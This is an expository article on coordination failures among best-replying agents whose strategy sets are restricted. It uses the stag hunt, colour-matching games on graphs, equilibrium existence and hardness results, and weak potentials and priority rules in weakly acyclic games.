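# Coordination failures among best-replying agents with restricted strategy sets

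## Best replies, coordination games and restricted strategy sets

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has a set of agents, a strategy set for each agent (the strategies it may choose from), and a payoff to each agent for every profile, which is a combination of one strategy per agent. An agent's best reply is a strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing, and a better reply is any strategy that gives it a higher payoff than its present one. If every agent is playing a best reply, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the profile is an equilibrium (also called a Nash equilibrium).

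Many models in economics, engineering and machine learning use agents that do little more than repeatedly observe what the others are doing and switch to a best reply. In some classes of game, such agents reliably settle at an equilibrium. This can change when a rule, budget, hardware limit or habit removes some of the strategies. The original equilibrium may disappear, best replies may no longer lead to it, or the agents may settle on something worse than they could have had. Coordination failure is the general term for these outcomes. A restriction can also make coordination easier, and the same small example can show both effects.

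### The stag hunt

A coordination game rewards agents for matching each other's choices. In the stag hunt, a well-known example from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. In Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, two stag hunters get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0.

| | Agent 2 hunts Stag | Agent 2 hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
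| **Agent 1 hunts Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other agent hunts stag, Stag yields 4 and Hare yields 3, so the best reply is Stag. If the other agent hunts hare, Hare still yields 3 but Stag yields 0, so the best reply is Hare. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each agent plays one strategy for certain. Both agents play Stag in one and Hare in the other.

Both Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since it gives every agent at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium does. Both Hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy is the best reply to a partner equally likely to play either strategy. Against such a partner, Stag yields 2 on average and Hare yields 3, so, as Skyrms puts it, hunting stag takes a measure of trust.

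In a third equilibrium, the agents randomise. Suppose agent 2 hunts stag with probability *q*. Agent 1's expected payoff is then 4*q* from Stag and 3 from Hare. Agent 1 randomises only if these are equal, since otherwise it has a single best reply, so *q* = 3/4. The same calculation applies to agent 2, so each agent hunts stag with probability 3/4. They choose different actions with probability 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of 3, which either could have guaranteed by hunting hare.

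### Why play leaves the mixed equilibrium

If *q* rises from 0.75 to 0.76, Stag yields 3.04 and Hare yields 3, so agent 1's best reply is to hunt stag every time, and agent 2's best reply to that is also Stag. If *q* falls to 0.74 instead, Stag yields only 2.96, so agent 1 switches to Hare and agent 2 follows. Even at exactly 3/4, an agent has no incentive to keep its current strategy, because all its strategies yield the same payoff.

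In a smoothed version of the process, each agent steadily shifts its probability of hunting stag towards its current best reply. Some starting points then lead to the mixed equilibrium. If agent 1 starts at 0.70 and agent 2 at 0.90, agent 1's probability rises and agent 2's falls until both reach 0.75 at the same moment. If agent 2 starts at 0.91 instead, agent 1 crosses 0.75 first, and both then move towards Stag. The starting points that lead to the mixed equilibrium form a curve in the square of possible starting points. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) proves a general theorem that in almost every game of a large class that includes many coordination games, these dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium exponentially fast from almost every starting point.

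Some mixed equilibria are less fragile than this. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, start from the known result that, under standard learning dynamics, agents return after a small disturbance only to strict equilibria, where each agent would lose by any change of its own. No mixed equilibrium is strict, but some satisfy a weaker condition, under which agents that start nearby stay nearby. So and Ma link a version of this condition to the agents' joint interest. If a mixed equilibrium is stable in their sense, no nearby joint change raises every agent's payoff, not counting the part of each payoff that the agent's own choice cannot affect.

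The stag hunt fails this test. If the agents hunt stag with probabilities *p* and *q*, the subtraction leaves both with the same expression, 4(*p* − 3/4)(*q* − 3/4), which is zero at the mixed equilibrium and positive when both probabilities are above 3/4 or both are below it. By this measure, both agents would be better off away from the mixed equilibrium, and their separate best replies take them there.

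Agents can be forced to stay at a mixed equilibrium of this sort, but *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) finds that, in a coordination game with a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, at least one agent must then use a learning rule that is itself unstable. In the paper's example, when one strategy always gives this agent a payoff of 0 and the other always gives 1, the agent ends up playing the strategy that gives 0.

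*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows, however, that a large population can remain miscoordinated permanently if agents see only samples of what others do and the sample sizes differ a lot from agent to agent. The drift to pure equilibria therefore depends on agents replying to what the others are actually doing, or to large enough samples of it.

### Moving in turn and moving at once

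In best-reply dynamics, agents repeatedly switch to a best reply, one at a time unless stated otherwise. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) gives the usual rule for ties, under which an agent already playing a best reply keeps its strategy and any other agent picks at random among its best replies.

When the hunters start at (Stag, Hare), with agent 1's choice written first, play settles after one move, and the outcome depends on who moves first. If agent 1 does, it switches to Hare because agent 2 is hunting hare, and play stays at (Hare, Hare). If agent 2 does, it switches to Stag because agent 1 is hunting stag, and play stays at (Stag, Stag).

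Play in turn must settle because the game has a potential, a single function of all the agents' choices that rises whenever one agent improves its own payoff. In the stag hunt, the potential can be set to 1 when both play Stag, 3 when both play Hare and 0 at either mismatch. Only two kinds of move improve an agent's payoff. An agent that leaves a mismatch to join a stag hunter goes from 3 to 4, and the potential rises from 0 to 1. An agent that gives up hunting stag alone goes from 0 to 3, and the potential rises from 0 to 3. Since the potential rises at every step, no profile can recur, and with finitely many profiles the process has to stop. It can stop only at a pure equilibrium, where no single agent can improve.

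The potential is higher when both hunters choose Hare than when both choose Stag, although they earn less. It tracks what an agent loses by switching alone (3 from both Hare, 1 from both Stag) and doesn't measure the agents' payoffs.

Suppose both agents reply simultaneously, each to the other's last action. From (Stag, Hare), agent 1 replies to Hare with Hare and agent 2 replies to Stag with Stag, so play moves to (Hare, Stag). The next round returns them to (Stag, Hare), and the cycle repeats forever. Each agent averages 1.5 per round, half of what it could have earned by always hunting hare.

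Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that with two agents, such play can fail to reach an equilibrium only in this way, provided that the game has a potential and best replies are unique. Play ends either at an equilibrium or in a cycle of two profiles, and combining one agent's action from each profile gives two equilibria. For example, (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag) combine to give both Stag and both Hare. The reason is that the cycle contains two separate chains of replies. Agent 2 replies to agent 1's opening Stag with Stag, agent 1 replies to that with Stag, and so on. Agent 2's opening Hare starts a chain of Hares in the same way. Each chain is what would happen if the agents moved in turn, and each has reached an equilibrium, but at any given moment the two agents are in different chains.

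The swap is the likely outcome when two agents have enough strategies and the potential's values are random. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a bound that puts the probability of the swap starting within about ten rounds at 95 per cent or more. In their simulations with three or more agents, simultaneous replies instead reach an equilibrium more reliably as the number of strategies grows.

In games without a potential, agents who take turns may still fail to reach an equilibrium, and the order in which they move affects whether they do. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) compares two orders of play across all games of a given size. If agents move in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they reach a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the games grow. If a randomly chosen agent moves each time and there are more than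 two agents, they reach a pure equilibrium in nearly every game that has one.

### Kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction deletes strategies. Each agent keeps a subset of its strategies, the payoffs stay the same, and the result is the restricted game. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* calls this a restriction of the game, and Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, calls it a subgame. A restricted equilibrium is a profile in which every agent plays a best reply from among its remaining strategies.

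An agent may also keep its whole strategy set but compare only part of it each time it revises. For example, a controller may be able to turn a dial only one notch at a time. Its constrained action set, the actions it may move to next, then depends on its current action. Milchtaich studies rules of this general type under the condition that the rule leaves some agent an improving move whenever the agents are not at an equilibrium. The rule then changes the paths that play can take but not the equilibria. Without this condition, agents can stop at a profile that is not an equilibrium, because the strategies they compared did not include one with a higher payoff.

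In other cases, an agent's options depend on what another agent has chosen. Suppose the field has only one hare, so a hunter can choose Hare only while the other hunts stag. Both strategy sets still contain Hare, but the agents can't both choose it. At (Stag, Hare), agent 1 would like to switch to Hare but can't, while agent 2 can switch to Stag and gains by doing so. The only remaining equilibrium is (Stag, Stag).

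The last kind of restriction applies to whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its action probabilities, in each situation it can face. Skyrms gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1. The game continues after each round with probability 0.6, so it lasts 2.5 rounds on average, and only two policies are allowed: always defect, or cooperate until the other agent defects and then defect for good. Two agents with the second policy get 7.5 each, and two constant defectors get 5 each. If one agent uses each policy, the constant defector gets 7 and the other gets 4. Each policy is the best reply to itself, so Skyrms has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt (in a slightly looser sense, as the defector's payoff now depends on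 its partner) by repeating the game and limiting the agents to two of the many possible policies.

### Four ways to fail

Restricting strategy sets can remove every pure equilibrium from a game that has one. In an example from Milchtaich, agent 1 opens with left or right, and agent 2 sees the opening and answers left or right. A strategy for agent 2 specifies an answer to each opening, so agent 2 has four strategies. Agent 2 does best to answer right to both openings. If that strategy and the strategy of always answering left are removed, each of the two remaining strategies answers right to one opening and left to the other. Agent 1 then picks the opening that gets the answer left, agent 2 switches strategy to answer right to that opening, agent 1 switches opening, and the cycle repeats. The restricted game still has a mixed equilibrium, since Nash proved that every finite game has at least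 one equilibrium when agents may randomise.

Agents may also be unable to reach an equilibrium that exists. Suppose a hunter who has taken up hare hunting can never go back to stag. It is still an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, but hunters who start anywhere else both end up hunting hare. Much of the theory concerns weakly acyclic games, in which, from every starting point, some sequence of single-agent improvements leads to a pure equilibrium.

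Agents might also reach an equilibrium but be unable to stay there, as with the mixed equilibrium in the stag hunt. Or they may settle firmly on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another, as when both hunt hare. Skyrms points out that under a large class of adaptive processes, a population in which almost everyone hunts hare returns to everyone hunting hare, and that rare random errors do not help much, since in the standard models the population still hunts hare almost all the time.

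### What a restriction keeps and what it creates

An equilibrium is still an equilibrium after some strategies are deleted, as long as all the strategies played in it remain. At the original equilibrium, each agent's strategy gives it at least as high a payoff as any other strategy in its set, given what the others do. The restricted set is part of the original set, so this is still true of the strategies that remain.

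The same argument covers mixed equilibria, provided that every strategy played with positive probability remains available. *Mistakes in Games* (2019) proves a special case of this result for two-player zero-sum games, where removing strategies that no equilibrium uses preserves every original equilibrium but may add new ones.

Restricting strategy sets can create new equilibria because each agent's strategy only has to be a best reply among the strategies that remain. Milchtaich shows that removing a strategy that is never a best reply to anything the others might do creates no new pure equilibrium. An agent who could improve in the full game can do so by switching to a best reply, which by definition has not been deleted. The deletion can be repeated on the remaining game without changing the set of pure equilibria.

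Other deletions can create equilibria better than any in the original game. The only equilibrium of Skyrms's one-shot prisoner's dilemma gives each agent 2, but if Defect is deleted from both sets, each earns 3. The agents would not make these deletions themselves, because whichever agent gave up Defect last would gain by keeping it. *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009) studies players who can rule out some of their own actions in stages before they play, and shows that in some other games they do so and reach outcomes better than every equilibrium of the original game.

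Deleting strategies can also create an equilibrium worse than all the old ones. If agent 1 is left with only Stag and agent 2 with only Hare, (Stag, Hare) becomes an equilibrium because neither agent has another strategy to switch to, and agent 1 gets 0 every time they play.

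## When agents have no strategy in common

Suppose three friends each have a phone that runs only two messaging apps. One phone runs *a* and *b*, another runs *a* and *c*, and the last runs *b* and *c*. Any two friends have an app in common, but no app runs on all three phones. If every phone ran all three apps, everyone using the same app would be an equilibrium, whichever app it was. The restriction rules out these outcomes, and whether the friends can settle on another depends on who benefits from matching whom.

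Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015) study games of this type in *Coordination Games on Graphs*. The agents are the nodes of a graph, the strategies are colours, and each agent has its own set of colours to choose from. An agent's payoff is the number of its neighbours with the same colour. The motivating example is customers who choose between phone companies or social networks and benefit when their friends choose the same one.

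### Links that count for both agents

In an undirected graph, each agent gets a point for every link to an agent of the same colour. These games always have a pure equilibrium, because the number of links between same-coloured agents is a potential.

Deleting colours can't stop best replies from reaching an equilibrium when agents take turns. An agent's payoff is the number of matches on its own links, and those are the only links affected when it switches colour. The total number of matches in the graph therefore changes by exactly the amount the agent gains. Every improving move adds at least one match, and there can't be more matches than links, so agents on a graph with 50 links settle within 50 improving moves, whichever colours each agent has available.

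However, the equilibrium can be very bad. In an example from Apt and colleagues that works on any graph, each agent can choose either a private colour that nobody else has or a common colour that everybody has. If all the agents choose their private colours, every payoff is zero, and no agent gains by switching alone to the common colour because none of its neighbours is using it. If they all choose the common colour, each agent gets its highest possible payoff. Removing the private colours would therefore make the agents better off than they are in the bad equilibrium.

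### Links that count for one agent

In *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs*, Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016) study games in which influence runs one way along each link. If a link runs from node 1 to node 2, node 2 earns a point for matching node 1, but node 1 earns nothing from the link. One suggested application is countries choosing between trade treaties. A country benefits from sharing a treaty with the countries it imports from, though they may import very little in return. The treaties open to a country depend partly on its location.

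The number of matches is no longer a potential, because a node that switches colour also affects the links that lead away from it, which count towards other nodes' payoffs but not its own. The node can gain one point by switching while three other nodes lose a point each.

A game without a potential may have no pure equilibrium. The paper's counterexample has nine nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a ring in which node 2 follows node 1, node 3 follows node 2, and node 1 follows node 3. Their colour sets are {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}, as with the three phones.

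The other six nodes adjust the payoffs. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 copy nodes 1, 2 and 3 and each have a link to the next node in the ring, so matching the previous node in the ring is worth 2 points instead of 1. Nodes 7, 8 and 9 have one colour each, and their links give node 1 a point for choosing *a*, node 2 a point for choosing *c* and node 3 a point for choosing *b*. *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs* (Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) presents essentially the same game with only three nodes. It gives each link in the ring a weight of 2 and each node a bonus of 1 for one of its colours.

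The only colour that nodes 1 and 3 share is *b*. If node 3 has *b*, node 1 earns 2 from *b* and 1 from *a*, so its best reply is *b*. If node 3 has *c*, node 1 can't match it, so its best reply is *a*, which earns 1. By the same reasoning, node 2's best reply is *a* if node 1 has *a*, and *c* otherwise. Node 3's best reply is *c* if node 2 has *c*, and *b* otherwise. Once nodes 4, 5 and 6 have copied the nodes they follow, the eight combinations give the following results.

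| Colours of nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|
| *a*, *a*, *b* | Node 1, to *b* |
| *b*, *a*, *b* | Node 2, to *c* |
| *b*, *c*, *b* | Node 3, to *c* |
| *b*, *c*, *c* | Node 1, to *a* |
| *a*, *c*, *c* | Node 2, to *a* |
| *a*, *a*, *c* | Node 3, to *b* |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | All three |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | All three |

In every row, some node gains by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. The first six rows form a loop, since each switch leads to the next row and the sixth leads back to the first. From either of the last two rows, one switch by any node takes play into the loop.

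The game has no equilibrium because the ring has an odd number of nodes. Each node either matches the node before it or takes its own bonus. It does best to match if the previous node has taken its bonus, and to take its own bonus if the previous node has matched. At an equilibrium, matching and bonus-taking would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three nodes.

There is still a mixed equilibrium. In the three-node version, each node can choose each of its colours with probability 1/2, which gives it an expected payoff of 1. The nodes do slightly better if they keep going round the loop, averaging 7/6 each when they spend equal time at each step.

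### What a common colour guarantees

If all nine nodes could also choose a colour *d*, the game would have an equilibrium in which every node chooses *d*. Each node would earn a point from every link that leads to it, which is the most it could earn. For the same reason, the unrestricted game, where every node can choose *a*, *b* or *c*, has at least three pure equilibria, one for each colour. Deleting colours from the nodes' strategy sets removes all the pure equilibria and creates no new ones.

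This argument also works if links have different weights, but it can fail if nodes receive bonuses, because a large enough bonus for another colour makes a node switch away from the common colour.

A common colour also doesn't guarantee that agents can reach an equilibrium. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, give an example with twelve nodes that all have the same three colours. Everyone choosing the same colour is an equilibrium, but from one starting point the nodes never reach an equilibrium. Nine start with colours that they can't gain by changing, whatever the other three do. The other three form a one-way ring, and each can always get at least 3 from one colour but never more than 2 from another. The choices of the nine settled nodes therefore have the same effect as deleting a colour from each of the other three, which choose between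 their two remaining colours and go round the same loop as before.

### Telling whether an equilibrium exists

Deciding whether a game on a directed graph has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even if every link has a weight of 1 and there are no bonuses. A proposed equilibrium is easy to check by testing whether any node could gain by switching. But no known method quickly finds an equilibrium, or shows that there is none, on every graph. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

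A network of 100 nodes with two colours per node has about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, far too many to check one by one. Someone who removes options from agents in a large network therefore can't rely on a fast general test of whether an equilibrium remains. Many networks may still be easy to test, since NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three statements about the variables to hold. Apt and colleagues represent each variable by a node that chooses between the colours "true" and "false", and each condition by a copy of the ring from the counterexample. Each node in the ring also has a link from the node for the variable that its statement is about.

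If the variable's colour makes the statement hold, the ring node earns 4 points by matching it, more than it can earn otherwise. It then keeps that colour, and the rest of the ring can settle. If none of the three statements holds, the ring has no stable combination of colours. The whole network therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the variables can satisfy every condition.

### Networks where some order of moves always works

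If the graph has no directed cycles, an equilibrium always exists and agents can reach one from any starting point. The nodes can choose in an order that puts each node after all those that influence it, so no node has a reason to switch again later. Without bonuses, this takes at most *n* − 1 switches for *n* nodes, because nothing influences the first node and it therefore has no reason to switch.

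Other orders work too, but they can take much longer. *Self-Stabilization Through the Lens of Game Theory* (Apt and Shoja, 2019) considers a chain of nodes that all have the same colours available but start with different ones. Ten nodes need 9 switches if they update from the front of the chain, but 45 if the nodes at the back always go first, because each node then copies every colour that passes down the chain.

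A single one-way ring also has an equilibrium, provided there are no weights or bonuses. Suppose the nodes take turns in order, starting with node 1. Each switch affects only the next node, so after nodes 1 to *n* − 1 have had a turn, only node *n* can gain by switching. If node *n* switches to blue, node 1 may follow, then node 2, and so on. The spread stops at the first node that is already blue or doesn't have blue in its set. A node without blue has nothing to gain by switching, since the only node that influences it now has a colour it can't match. If no node stops the spread, the whole ring turns blue. There are at most 2*n* − 1 switches, and missing colours can only shorten the final round.

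The order of moves matters here. Suppose every node in the ring can play either *a* or *b*, and node 1 plays *a* while all the others play *b*. Node 2 can gain by copying node 1, and node 1 can then gain by copying node *n*. The single *a* has now moved from node 1 to node 2. Repeating this pair of moves from each node to the next carries the *a* round the ring forever, even though the ring would be in equilibrium if all the nodes played *a* or all played *b*.

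This endless path depends on the wrong node moving first every time. In a ring of three nodes, two nodes can gain by switching at each step, and a switch by one of them ends the process. If one of the two is picked at random to move, play lasts two moves on average. The ring is a weakly acyclic game. Simon and Wojtczak point out that in any such game, play in random order almost surely reaches an equilibrium, provided that every improving move always has at least some fixed chance of happening. Reaching the equilibrium may take a long time.

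The same approach works for larger networks if every strongly connected component is a single node or a simple ring. A strongly connected component is a largest possible set of nodes that can all influence one another, directly or through others. The components can settle one at a time, in the order in which influence runs between them. The outside nodes that influence a ring settle before it does, so matching one of them gives a fixed bonus. A ring with bonuses but no unusual weights settles in at most three times as many switches as it has nodes, so the whole network needs fewer than 3*n* switches.

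Rings that share nodes are harder to settle, because settling one ring can disturb its neighbour. Apt and colleagues show that an open chain of rings, where each ring shares one node with the next, still settles if the nodes move in the right order. In computer networks, token ring systems use single rings and some Ethernet systems use chains of rings.

An equilibrium always exists on any graph if the game has only two colours. First, any node that gains by switching to blue does so, until no more can. Then any node that gains by switching to red does so. No node gains by going back to blue afterwards, because the second stage only reduces the number of blue nodes, which makes blue less attractive. Each node switches at most once in each stage, so there are at most 2*n* switches. The result holds even if some nodes have only one of the two colours, so a counterexample like the nine-node game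 needs at least three colours.

The table gives the number of switches that is always enough if the nodes move in a suitable order.

| Network of *n* nodes | Switches needed at most |
|---|---|
| No directed cycles, no bonuses | *n* − 1 |
| One ring, any weights, no bonuses | 2*n* − 1 |
| One ring with bonuses, all weights 1 | 3*n* − 1 |
| One ring, any weights, bonuses at two nodes | 3*n* |
| One ring with bonuses, two weights other than 1 | 4*n* − 1 |
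| Open chain of *m* rings with *v* nodes each, no weights or bonuses | 3*vm*³ |
| Two colours | 2*n* |

The three-node ring with no equilibrium has three bonuses and three weights other than 1. The results for rings show that a counterexample of this kind must have at least three of each.

### When groups can move together

An equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one agent at a time. A strong equilibrium is a profile in which no group of agents can all get higher payoffs by changing strategies together.

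Apt and colleagues give an example with two nodes that influence each other. Node 1 can choose *a* or *c*, and node 2 can choose *b* or *c*. If they choose *a* and *b*, both get 0, and neither gains by switching to *c* alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is not a strong equilibrium, because both would get 1 if they switched to *c* together.

On a directed graph, a group can gain by leaving an equilibrium only if it contains a ring of nodes that all switch to the same colour. Otherwise, some member would switch to a colour that none of its influencers in the group was adopting, and it could make the same gain alone. So if the graph has no directed cycles, every equilibrium is strong. On a single ring, the only group that can improve on an equilibrium is the whole ring.

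Undirected graphs always have an equilibrium that no single agent or pair can improve on, but some have none that also holds against groups of three. Apt and colleagues give an example with ten agents. Six are the corners of an octahedron, each with two of four colours, and the other four each have a single colour and a link to one corner. Each colour is available to exactly three corners, which form a triangle. Any two of these triangles share a corner, so only one triangle can match at a time. Whatever colours the agents choose, some group of at most three can gain by switching, often by taking a member away from the triangle that currently matches.

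If an equilibrium does withstand group moves, there is a limit to how bad it can be. Suppose no group of up to *k* agents can improve on it, where *k* is at least 2. On an undirected graph with *n* agents, the highest possible total payoff is then at most 2(*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1) times the total at this equilibrium. With 101 agents and groups of up to 11, the ratio is at most 20, and the paper has an example where it is 19. The total at a strong equilibrium is at least half the highest possible. There is no such limit if agents can only move alone, as the example with private colours shows.

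### Agents that prefer to differ

Best replies can also fail to settle when every agent has the same strategies available but some agents prefer not to match their neighbours. The smallest example is matching pennies, where two agents each choose heads or tails, one wanting to match and the other wanting to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them gains by switching.

In a one-way ring where every agent has the same two actions, an equilibrium exists only if the number of agents that prefer to differ from the agent before them is even. Going round the ring, the action must change at each of these agents, stay the same at all the others, and return to its starting value after a full circle. The three-node colour game works like a ring with three agents that prefer to differ. Although all its nodes are rewarded for matching, their private colour sets and bonuses make them act as if they were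 rewarded for differing.

*Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which undirected networks of coordinating and anti-coordinating agents settle. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. A coordinating agent's best reply is 1 if at least a fraction *r* of its neighbours, weighted by link strength, choose 1. An anti-coordinating agent's best reply is 1 if at most that fraction do.

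An equilibrium exists if at least a fraction *r* of each coordinating agent's total link weight is with other coordinating agents. The coordinating agents can then all choose 1, and none of them will gain by switching, whatever the anti-coordinating agents do. With those choices fixed, the game between the remaining agents has a potential, so they reach an equilibrium too. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one six-agent example with a single anti-coordinating agent, removing a link between two coordinating agents breaks the condition but leaves an equilibrium, and no equilibrium remains after a second link is removed.

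Even when an equilibrium exists, the coordinating agents may split into camps and fail to reach it. One example with ten agents, one of them anti-coordinating, has two equilibria in which all the coordinating agents choose the same action. But if four particular coordinating agents start with 1 and another four start with 0, play never reaches an equilibrium. Arditti and colleagues rule this out with a further condition. For every division of the coordinating agents into two camps, at least one coordinating agent must have too few links to its own camp to stay there, even if all its anti-coordinating neighbours side with that camp. From any starting point, some sequence of best replies then leads to an equilibrium in which the coordinating agents all choose the same action.

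Play that never settles is sometimes useful. In 1974, Edsger Dijkstra described a ring of machines that recovers by itself from any faulty state, and Apt and Shoja show that it corresponds to a game without an equilibrium. Machine 1 does best with a different colour from the machine before it, and every other machine does best with the same colour as the one before it. If all the others match, the whole ring has the same colour and machine 1 switches, so some machine can always move.

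The aim is to reach a state where exactly one machine can move at a time and the turn passes round the ring forever. With at least as many colours as machines, the ring always reaches such a state if machine 1 may switch only to the next colour in a fixed cycle. If machine 1 may instead switch to any colour that improves its payoff, then in a ring of more than three machines some sequences of moves never reach such a state.

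## Equilibria that best replies cannot reach

A game may have a pure equilibrium that best replies never lead to, even when the agents take turns and would all earn more there. A graph of the possible moves shows when this happens. The improvement graph has a point for each profile and an arrow for each switch by which one agent raises its own payoff. Milchtaich also uses the best-improvement graph, which keeps only the arrows that end at a best reply. In both graphs, the pure equilibria are the points with no arrow leading out, because an agent that can improve can do so by switching to a best reply.

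If the graph has no loops, play must end at an equilibrium, whatever order the agents move in. A game has no loops if and only if it has a potential. In a game without loops, one potential is minus the length of the longest path starting at each profile, which rises with every move because each move leaves a shorter path ahead.

In a weakly acyclic game, improving moves may form loops, but every profile has a path of improving moves to a pure equilibrium, so agents who choose among these moves at random eventually reach one. In a game that is not weakly acyclic, at least one profile has no such path, and agents who start there never stop moving.

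### Matching pennies with a way out

Whether agents reach an equilibrium can depend on whether they play only best replies. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives an example in which two agents play matching pennies with strategies H and T, and each also has a third strategy, X.

| | Agent 2 plays H | Agent 2 plays T | Agent 2 plays X |
|---|---|---|---|
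| **Agent 1 plays H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays X** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

The only pure equilibrium is (X, X), which gives both agents their highest payoff. If neither starts with X, they never reach it by best replies. From (H, H), agent 2 switches to T and agent 1 follows, then agent 2 returns to H and agent 1 follows again. Each agent averages 1 on this loop, a third of what it would earn at (X, X). If exactly one agent starts with X and the other moves first, the other joins it at X. If the agent at X moves first, it gives up X and the loop begins.

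Agent 1 could end the loop by choosing a smaller improvement. At (H, T) it earns 0, and it could earn 2 by switching to T or 1 by switching to X. If it switches to X and agent 2 moves next, agent 2's best reply is also X, which takes them to the equilibrium (X, X). Suppose agent 1 picks at random between its two improving moves, and the next mover at (X, T), where both agents can gain, is also chosen at random. Each lap of the loop then has a 1 in 4 chance of ending at (X, X). The game is therefore weakly acyclic, but not if agents may use only best replies.

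If both agents lose X, the game becomes matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. There is also no pure equilibrium if only one agent loses X. If agent 2 can't play X, agent 1 still gains by moving from H to X when agent 2 plays T, but agent 2 can't then switch to X as well, and agent 1 moves on to T.

Large two-agent games are often like this one. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) considers games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. As the number of strategies grows, the share of such two-agent games that are weakly acyclic falls towards zero under best replies and rises towards one under better replies. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* shows that if two agents have *m* strategies each and all payoffs are random, best replies reach a pure equilibrium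 with probability close to √(π/*m*) when *m* is large. With 100 strategies each, that probability is about 18 per cent, although about 63 per cent of such games have a pure equilibrium.

### Forbidding moves so that play settles

A potential rises with every improving move, but a weak potential need only rise with at least one improving move from each profile that is not an equilibrium. Milchtaich shows that a game has a weak potential exactly when it is weakly acyclic. One weak potential is minus the number of moves on the shortest path from a profile to an equilibrium. In the game with H, T and X, this is 0 at (X, X) and −1 at the four profiles where exactly one agent plays X. On the loop, it is −2 at (H, T), −3 at (H, H), −4 at (T, H) and −5 at (T, T).

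A weak potential can help decide which moves to forbid. Milchtaich uses the term "priority rule" for the kind of rule described in the first section, which forbids some improving moves but never all of them. In the game above, 5 of the 13 improving moves lower the weak potential. One of these is agent 1's best reply at (H, T), which lowers the potential from −2 back to −5. If a rule forbids these five moves, agents reach (X, X) from any starting point in at most five moves.

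The same method works in every weakly acyclic game. Forbidding moves can thus make agents settle in a game where removing a single strategy would leave no profile where they could settle. But whoever writes the rule has to know how far each profile is from an equilibrium, which requires examining the whole game.

In a game of perfect information, agents act one after another and see everything that has happened so far. One such game is Milchtaich's example from the first section, in which agent 1 opens left or right and agent 2 answers. Best replies can cycle there even if agent 2 keeps all four of its strategies. When agent 2 corrects its answer to the current opening from left to right, it can also change its answer to the other opening from right to left without lowering its payoff. Agent 1 then has a reason to switch to the other opening, where the same thing happens.

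Milchtaich's priority rule forbids a switch that contains idle changes of this kind. Every strategy that combines parts of the old and new ones must give the agent a lower payoff than the new one. Agent 2 may then correct only the answer that affects its payoff, after which it answers both openings correctly and play settles. Milchtaich proves that under this rule no finite game of perfect information has a loop, so all such games are weakly acyclic. The result does not extend to restricted games, since the restricted version of this example in the first section has no pure equilibrium.

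### Deletions that do no harm

If a game has a potential, it also works for any restricted version of the game, because every improving move in the restricted game is an improving move in the full game. Every restricted game therefore has a pure equilibrium, and agents who take turns always reach one. This is why the games on undirected graphs kept both properties when agents had private colour sets. Yamamori and Takahashi (2002), in *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition*, note that supermodular games also have a pure equilibrium in every restricted game. In supermodular games, strategies are ordered, and an agent gains more from moving to a higher strategy when the others' strategies are higher.

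Best replies that always settle in the full game can still loop when agents' strategy sets are restricted. Suppose agent 2 in matching pennies also has a third strategy that gives it a payoff of 3 whatever agent 1 does, and that agent 1's best reply to this strategy is H. Agent 2 switches to the third strategy at its first chance and keeps it, and agent 1 then plays H, so best replies always reach an equilibrium. Removing the third strategy leaves matching pennies, where best replies loop. The potential argument fails because an agent's second-best reply becomes its best reply when a restriction removes the best one.

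Deleting strategies that are never a best reply creates no new pure equilibrium, as explained in the first section, and removes none, since every strategy in an equilibrium is a best reply. If repeated deletion of this kind ends in a game where every profile is an equilibrium, the original game is weakly acyclic under best replies. Milchtaich proves this with a weak potential, which is the average number of deletion rounds that the strategies in a profile survive. At any profile that is not an equilibrium, the agent whose strategy is deleted earliest has a best reply that survives longer, because all the other agents' strategies survive at least as long as its current one. Switching to that reply raises the average.

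These results apply only to pure equilibria. Some strategies are best replies only when another agent randomises, so deleting one may still remove a mixed equilibrium. The results also do not protect X in the earlier game, because X is each agent's best reply to X.

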